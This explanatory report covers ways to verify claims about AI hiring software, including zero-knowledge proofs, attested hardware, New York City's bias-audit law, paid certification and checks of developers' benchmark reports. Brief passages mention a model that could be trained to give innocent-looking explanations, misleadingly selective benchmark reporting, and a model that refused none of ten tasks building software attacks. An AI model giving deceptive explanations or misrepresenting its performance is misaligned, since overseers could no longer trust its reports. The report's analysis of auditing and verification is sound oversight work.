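With 3,800 checks per group, a vendor that misstates the gap by one percentage point has about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. Franzese and colleagues at one point give the same figure for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for that number. Still, about 920 checks per group would catch a one-point misstatement 99% of the time, however many decisions the vendor has made.

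For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the audit with 7,600 checks took around 83 minutes on a laptop. OATH also deals with unrepresentative test data, because a vendor that chose easy CVs for its first proof would still have to pass the audit on real ones. It assumes that the parties do not collude and that people submit their details truthfully. In hiring, the employer's software would probably send the fingerprints on applicants' behalf, so the auditor would have to trust the employer too.

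### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the reasons she receives come from the model that rejected her. The vendor could have explained a different model, or tried several settings and picked the most harmless result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a proof that the vendor ran LIME correctly on the model it had committed to.

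Whoever chooses the altered copies that LIME uses can influence the explanation, so ExpProof prevents either party from choosing them. The vendor commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two together determine the copies. The vendor then proves that it generated the copies from those numbers, that the committed model scored them, and that LIME's weighted sum fits the scores to within a small margin of the best possible fit. Proving this margin takes much less computation than repeating the fitting inside the proof.

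ExpProof used 300 copies and reported the five most important inputs. For networks with two layers of 16 units each, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The researchers also tried small forests of five or six decision trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof software required, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

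A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby input that gets the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. This can be more informative for an applicant far from the cut-off, since small changes to her CV may not change the result. But a proof took 4.85 minutes, versus 1.17 minutes for the comparable version of ordinary LIME.

A valid proof shows the applicant that the vendor followed the agreed method. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations, and LIME's explanation may be unfaithful to the model even when everyone is honest. Proofs of this kind are still rare. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves how much each training example contributed to a model's performance, using a Shapley-type score. That could help pay data suppliers fairly, but it would not tell an applicant why she failed.

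### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems handle models thousands of times larger, sometimes by proving a weaker claim. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap in selection rates without running the model on any individual. It uses the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as how much men and women differ on average in each input. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds on a laptop.

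The limit is too loose to constrain the gap, which can never exceed 1. For three smaller networks trained on census data, the measured gaps were 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007, but the proved limits were 98.37, 56.99 and 54.79. The limits do rank the networks in the same order as the measured gaps, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using them as scores to compare against reference models of the same design. A buyer could learn from such a score that one version is probably fairer than another, but not that either would pass the four-fifths rule.

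Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove a stronger statement, that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Their system, PANDA, replaces each curved function in the network with a straight line above it and another below, then carries these limits through to the output. Finding good lines takes a long search, which the vendor does outside the proof. Checking at most four points is enough to prove that a line never crosses the curve.

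PANDA took 226 to 334 seconds on one processor core to generate a proof for networks with 2.9 million parameters that recognise handwritten digits, and checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. It took about 20 seconds for a question classifier from the verification competition. On FairProof's own small benchmark, PANDA generated a proof in roughly half the time FairProof took.

| System | What the proof establishes | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Time to check |
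|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | One person's decision does not depend on protected attributes, within a distance | Two hidden layers, of 8 and 2 units | About 1.2 minutes on credit data | Seconds |
| ExpProof (2025) | The vendor ran LIME correctly on one decision | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds |
| FairZK (2025) | An upper limit on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 16 seconds |
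| PANDA (2026) | One decision withstands small input changes | 2.9 million parameters | 226 to 334 seconds | 10 to 14 seconds |

PANDA's times come from versions of the underlying protocols that do not yet hide the weights, and Zhong and colleagues expect full secrecy to increase the proving time by a small factor. The proof applies to a rounded version of the model rather than the original. Azkaban, a competing system, guarantees that rounding cannot invalidate the result, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower than PANDA and produces much larger proofs.

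Proofs for language models are still far from practical. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a basic fairness audit of 385 men and 385 women would take eight days, or more if the screener wrote an assessment of each applicant. That is slow but not unreasonable for an annual audit. Proving robustness for a model of that size would be harder, because each proof would have to cover a whole range of inputs.

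### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner. It can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which program and data it loaded. The vendor could load the encrypted model and the assessor the test CVs. Only the results and the model's fingerprint would come out, so neither side would see what the other had loaded.

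This should take far less computation than a proof, because the processor simply runs the model. For its larger networks, PANDA took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long to prove a result as an ordinary verifier took to calculate it. Hardware is therefore the more realistic choice for a screener built on a large language model. The same method could cover live decisions if the vendor ran the product in the protected area all year.

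Attested hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. If someone finds a way to break into the protected area, the signed statements become worthless, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends only on its mathematics and on software that anyone can inspect. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this risk when they grade audit evidence. They rank a system's own account of what it did lowest, followed by logs that the provider controls and then logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds. Records from attested hardware rank highest, provided that nobody has compromised the hardware.

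### What a proof leaves open

A proof or an attestation can establish that someone carried out a computation correctly, but not that the computation was worth doing. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of a secure but badly designed audit "well-attested irrelevance". For example, the screening vendor could prove an excellent impact ratio on easy CVs, and the figure would still be useless to a hospital hiring porters.

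Genuine records can be incomplete as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that took signed readings of 3,413 public web addresses. In 74 cases the reading stopped exactly at the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a reading would be valid, but the page was probably longer. A vendor's log of decisions could also be incomplete, for instance if it left out every application that arrived by email. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it excludes.

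As with ordinary tests, the assessor should fix the criterion and the data before the vendor generates any proof. OATH uses real decisions, which removes much of the vendor's freedom to choose the data, but somebody still has to decide whether demographic parity or equal opportunity suits the job. Cryptography also makes weak claims look more impressive, and few buyers would notice that a "mathematically proven" limit of 54.79 is meaningless.

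### Keeping a finding valid after an update

The results of even a well-chosen test apply only to the version the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the screener, a fairness finding might hold as long as the model's fingerprint, the cut-off score and the number format stay the same. If the product uses a language model, the list should include the vendor's instructions to the model.

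A commitment automates part of this. Once the vendor changes any weight, proofs from the new model no longer match the published string, so anyone can see that the old certificate has expired. But even a harmless correction invalidates the certificate, as a complete redesign would. Fast proofs would make this tolerable, since a vendor could repeat a six-minute computation with every release.

A finding can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. If the hospital starts advertising in a new region, the applicants may differ from those in the audit, and the impact ratio may fall even though the fingerprint is the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how the company is run. For the hospital, monitoring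 could be as simple as recalculating selection rates each quarter and calling the assessor back if the ratio drops below a level agreed in advance.

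## What New York City's compulsory bias audits revealed

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and under it employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit's figures. Voluntary labelling involves much weaker requirements, so the law is a good test of how much compulsion and outside auditors achieve.

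### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Under the rule, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

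Suppose two New York hospitals buy the same CV-screening software. One ranks applicants mainly by the software's score, and the other gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating. Only the first hospital needs an audit, although the software scores applicants the same way at both.

An employer covered by the law can use the software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

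The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law does not require figures for age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that links this omission, and the law's definition of the software it covers, to industry lobbying.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking that law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

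The City of New York's rule includes a sample audit of 2,571 applicants, with 23 impact ratios. Only the ratio for Native American women, 0.789, is below the usual benchmark of four-fifths. The software selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could also leave the group out of the impact ratios, because the rule allows this for any group under 2% of the data.

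### Why so few audits turned up

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits as job seekers would, about five months after the law took effect. They checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that the law did not cover the way they used it. Others may have sent notices by email, or posted an audit somewhere the students did not look. But some may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld the results. In every case, an outsider sees only a website without an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

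The compliance rate cannot be calculated because there is no reliable count of the employers the law covers. If the law covered 5% of the 391 employers, about 20 would have needed an audit, and the 18 reports would mean that nearly all of them complied. If it covered half, the compliance rate would be about 9%.

Employers have a financial reason to decide that the law does not cover them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring such a case. An employer's lawyers might therefore prefer to risk a fine than to publish the figures.

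Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months. They found 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, from 31 organisations and 11 known auditors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue.

The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their figures against it, so they had to drop it. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the software, but others probably missed the yearly deadline.

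### What the published ratios show

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each set of comparisons separately and found a low ratio in 23% of them. In 41% of those sets, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

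Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 different reports, and 96% were above 0.8. This largely agrees with the 53% figure, but looks much more favourable because it counts ratios rather than audits. If 4% of all ratios were low, and they occurred at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios each would contain at least one low ratio. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that most hiring tools discriminate. Many of the ratios also describe small groups, for which one or two decisions can move the ratio across the 0.8 threshold.

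Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had not used the group with the highest rate as the baseline. This can hide a low ratio. If the software selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 45% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.75 compared with the first group but 0.90 compared with the second.

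### Random scores and borrowed data

About 75% of the reports used records of real candidates, and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the auditor had used.

Some of the test data was useless for detecting bias. In some cases the auditor used a random-number function to score invented applicants. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, even if the real software is badly biased. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. An employer could post either result as its bias audit.

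Real records can also mislead, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same software. Suppose that at one hospital the screener advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. At the vendor's other customers, it advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, so the hospital can publish a ratio of 0.96 even though its own ratio is far below the benchmark.

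Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and think the reports probably reused the same analyses. The law permits this, but a job applicant at JetBlue might reasonably assume that the figures describe JetBlue's applicants. The researchers also could not identify the type of job in 62% of the audits, which matters because a tool may treat groups differently in different jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

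The rule also has a weakness for software that scores candidates, because the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, while employers choose their own cut-offs. Groups that pass equally often at one cut-off can differ sharply at a higher one, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

### How missing data changes the results

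In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how much excluding them could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did this themselves. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown sex. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

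s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the software rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the highest group's published rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose an audit reports that the software selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.80, but leaves out 30 applicants of unknown sex. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 40/130 = 31%, if none of them were selected, to 70/130 = 54%, if all were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.62 and 1.08. The published ratio of 0.80 is therefore compatible with either a serious disadvantage or a slight advantage for women.

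Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That calculation allows for all of the unknown applicants belonging to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if half of the known applicants were women, 15 of the 30 unknown applicants would be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.70 and 0.96.

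The researchers doubt the second assumption too, because their literature review suggested that people who do not state their sex or race differ from those who do. Both percentages describe the worst case under an assumption, so they do not estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. But they show that many reassuring ratios depend on who the missing people were.

Auditors could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate for the unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The employer already has this figure, so it would not need to ask applicants anything new. If the software in the example selected 14 of the 30, the women's rate would be lowest if only the 16 rejected applicants were women and highest if only the 14 selected ones were. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio would be between 0.69 and 0.95.

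### How the city enforced the law

DCWP normally protects consumers and workers from unfair business practices. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources for the job. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received many complaints.

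In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

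According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies had all published audits, and DCWP took their names from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Reviewing these companies could reveal bad audits but not employers that lacked a required audit. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts Local Law 144 audits, including the HireVue audits with matching results.

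For those employers, DCWP relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports 12 test calls and, over two years, two real complaints. With so few test calls, the true share of misdirected calls could be from about 43% to 95%, though even 43% would be a serious failure.

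The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants also have no reason to complain about software they have never heard of, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not notify them.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it.

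DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record and route complaints properly, to check that audits are repeated each year and to ask for demonstrations of the software. But Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. These refusals leave the largest gap in enforcement, because handling complaints better does little to uncover violations that nobody reports.

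Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. It is too early to tell whether any of this will lead to more or better audits.

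### Were the auditors to blame?

The rule bars anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rule's definition of an independent auditor does not mention the client's fee for the audit. In the rule's example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor passes records from several customers to the auditor. An auditor can therefore count as independent even if the vendor chose the records for the audit.

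There is some evidence that auditors were not independent enough. Timko and Schmidt list weak independence among the potential problems that the Comptroller found, but they don't give a number. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by this firm that recorded a failure. The firm may have been too lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their audits.

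Most of the weaknesses would remain if every auditor were completely independent. An auditor would still calculate scoring rates from the median and could still receive pooled records. It could report how many applicants were of unknown race but could not make applicants disclose their race. The auditor would never see software at an employer that had decided it was exempt, and could not make DCWP act on a bad result. Auditors interviewed by other researchers had trouble getting the data they needed, which is a problem of access rather than independence. The random scores are harder to excuse, because any competent auditor should have known that they could not reveal bias.

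Stricter rules on independence would therefore fix only a small part of what went wrong in New York. Wider coverage, better data and active enforcement would probably do more.

### What the law achieved

The law's defenders can point out that it produced figures that the voluntary schemes have not. Singapore's assurance sandbox keeps test results confidential, and a system can earn an A for fairness under a German graded label without a published impact ratio. In New York, dozens of organisations published selection rates by race and sex, and more than half of the audits contained a figure that could embarrass the employer or vendor. Without the law, outsiders would not have known that some audits used random scores. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results into a public dataset for other researchers.

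However, the published audits are unlikely to be typical. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. Researchers can use the figures to study how companies audit hiring software, but not to determine how common discrimination is or whether the law has reduced it.

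Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. They want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The agency would publish every audit in one place and keep the old versions. Each audit would identify the version of the software and the period its data covers. These changes would have saved the researchers most of their searching and let them follow a tool from year to year.

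Registration alone would miss employers who consider themselves exempt, because they would have nothing to register. A law could require them to file a short declaration naming their hiring software and explaining why it falls outside the rules. The second hospital in the earlier example would have to state that it gives the score and the recruiter's rating equal weight. DCWP could then request a sample of the hospital's hiring decisions and check whether that was true.

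## How accurate self-certification and paid certification have been

A company that certifies its own product gains from a good result whether or not the product deserves it. An outside auditor chosen and paid by the company has a similar incentive, because it will want to be hired again. Researchers have measured how often certification claims were false for factories, websites and phone apps. There is less evidence on AI, and it is newer, but outsiders have begun to re-test developers' results and check whether companies keep their promises.

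### When honesty pays

Suppose the CV-screening software has an impact ratio of 0.70, and the vendor knows this. Calling the software fair would bring in extra sales worth G. Someone exposes the false claim with probability d, and the vendor then pays a penalty F, which includes fines, refunds and lost customers. On average the false claim is worth G − d × F. Making no claim is worth nothing, so honesty pays only if:

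d × F > G

If the extra sales are worth $300,000, the penalty has to exceed $6 million when the chance of exposure is 5%, but only $600,000 when the chance is 50%.

The vendor may also be able to fix the software and then make the claim truthfully. In the table, the fix is assumed to cost $100,000 and the penalty is assumed to be $1 million.

| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Value of a false claim | Value of fixing the software first |
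|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 40% | $400,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

When the chance of exposure is 5%, lying is the vendor's most profitable choice. At 20%, the vendor does better to fix the software, though one that can't afford a fix would still lie. At 40%, even a vendor that can't afford a fix would do better to say nothing. Checks can therefore improve some products well before they are strict enough to deter every false claim. In New York, few complaints about hiring software reached the right agency, so the chance of exposure was probably close to zero.

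The auditor faces a similar calculation. If a lenient report keeps a client worth $200,000 in future fees and has a 2% chance of exposure, leniency pays unless exposure would cost the auditor more than $10 million.

The model omits conscience as a reason for honesty and assumes that the vendor knows whether its claim is true. A vendor that has never calculated its selection rates can make a false claim in good faith. In that case, a heavier penalty helps only if it leads the vendor to calculate them.

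### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors got work and were paid, then measured whether they told the truth (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. To prevent collusion, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many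 auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly in textiles. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
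- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56% were. This gap was 29 percentage points under the old system and about 5 under the new one, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%.

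The old system's figures for airborne dust look invented. Auditors reported 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range when the measurements were repeated. A reading just below the limit would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the new incentives changing how the same firms behaved, and not only from attracting more honest auditors.

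Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The model explains this well, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain, because it depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

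The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network.

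AI auditors often face the same incentives, since the developer commonly chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies. One charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

The 80% figure itself applies less well to AI audits. Dust has an agreed unit, limit and method of measurement, so repeating a reading exposes a lie. An auditor of hiring software can please a client without lying, for instance by pooling data from other employers. Re-checks would catch false figures but not choices that favour the client, unless someone had fixed the method beforehand. Software is easier to re-check than a chimney in one respect, because a conventional model should give the same scores whenever it receives the same CVs.

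Researchers could easily repeat one part of the study by checking whether published impact ratios for hiring software cluster just above 0.80. They might do so if auditors were misreporting results to help the software pass, just as the dust readings clustered just below the limit.

### Website trust seals

From the late 1990s, the company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that did not. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites automatically. Edelman sat on the firm's advisory board. The software entered a new email address into each site's forms and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also checked each program a site offered for spyware by installing it on a separate virtual computer.

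| Sites, among about half a million popular ones | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

An untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sellers have the most reason to buy a seal that is easy to get. The association was weaker, but still statistically significant, when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads.

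TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites told it about their own practices. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it required no changes after any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, accepted only businesses with a satisfactory record of handling complaints and checked about three dozen rules. Its result looks much better, but with 287 sites the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 3%, which includes the rate for sites without a seal. The scheme was also slow, and issued only 631 certificates before closing to new applicants.

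TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that passed had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's figures, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A better defence is that the seal covered privacy, and TRUSTe had no rules on how many emails a site could send or what its downloads contained. But Edelman tested for these things, and visitors probably thought the seal covered them.

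That makes the study more relevant to AI labels, since a hospital manager could misread an A grade for fairness in the same way. The study applies best to marks that a company can get by paying a fee and answering a questionnaire, and less when the buyers are professionals, who can ask for the report behind a mark. It would be hard to repeat for AI today because few products carry a mark.

The early holders of a new certification mark are a poor guide to later ones. Judged by how the sites later behaved, none of TRUSTe's first 28 members was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members it had by January 2006 were.

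### App privacy labels

Apple and Google have developers fill in a short label listing the data each app collects. These labels are self-certification on a huge scale, and researchers can check them against what the apps do.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) examined the code and network traffic of 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps whose labels said they collected no data, 80% contained at least one tracker library, ready-made code for following what users do. An app can contain such code without using it, so the share of false labels may be lower. *Lalaine* (2022) tested labels more directly by comparing those of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' data flows, and found some that did not match.

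*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) found inconsistencies between the label and the privacy policy for at least 40% of apps on Google's store. The study compared two statements by the same developer, so it does not establish which was wrong. Only about half of the apps on that store had a label.

Some of these errors are probably deliberate. *Honesty is the Best Policy* also cites evidence that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive data, so developers can benefit from leaving that out. Others are probably honest mistakes by developers who added someone else's code without knowing what it collects. A vendor that builds a CV screener on a licensed language model is in a similar position.

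App developers fill in privacy labels by answering relatively simple factual questions, such as whether the app collects a user's location, yet many seem to get the answers wrong. Self-declared labels for fairness or explainability require much more judgement, so they are unlikely to be more accurate unless somebody checks them.

### When self-reported scores hold up

AI developers have a better record when they report scores on a well-known public test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, re-tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the published scores. Seven of those scores came from the developers themselves, and the eighth from an outside tester whose result the developer had endorsed.

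None of the seven scores that developers reported for their own models differed from Epoch's measurements by a statistically significant amount. The self-reported scores were 1.1 percentage points higher on average, which could easily be chance. The largest excess was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The comparison would have missed a small exaggeration, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant.

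Developers are likely to report GPQA scores honestly because the claim is a single number, the questions are public, and outsiders can run the model themselves. An inflated score is likely to be exposed, so even a modest loss of reputation is enough to deter it. Developers' scores match independent runs, although Epoch AI notes that testers word the questions differently and use different settings even for simple tests like this.

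A vendor's claim that its screener selects men and women at similar rates meets none of these conditions if the applicants' records are private and only customers can use the software. The GPQA result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of such claims. It does suggest that the claims would be more believable if vendors published the test data and let outsiders test the software.

### Accurate scores and flattering choices

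A developer can report every score correctly and still give a misleading picture by choosing which tests to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reproduced the GPQA-Diamond result that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in 2026. The model appeared about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

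| Test | In DeepSeek's report? | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | No | 44% | 60% |

CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so it is not neutral. However, it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which removes the most obvious way to skew them. Part of the difference may arise because models saw the questions in public tests during training, but not those in unpublished ones.

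The pattern recurred two months later, when Z.ai, another Chinese developer, claimed that its GLM-5.2 model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) confirmed the developer's scores on two public tests. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI also judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building software attacks. The model also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so not everything Z.ai left out was unfavourable. Developers may omit a test because nobody asks for it, as well as to hide a bad result.

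Developers' own reports still rarely include outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights, and only eight included a third-party evaluation. In 22, at least some scores for rival models came from other reports, where the testing conditions may have differed.

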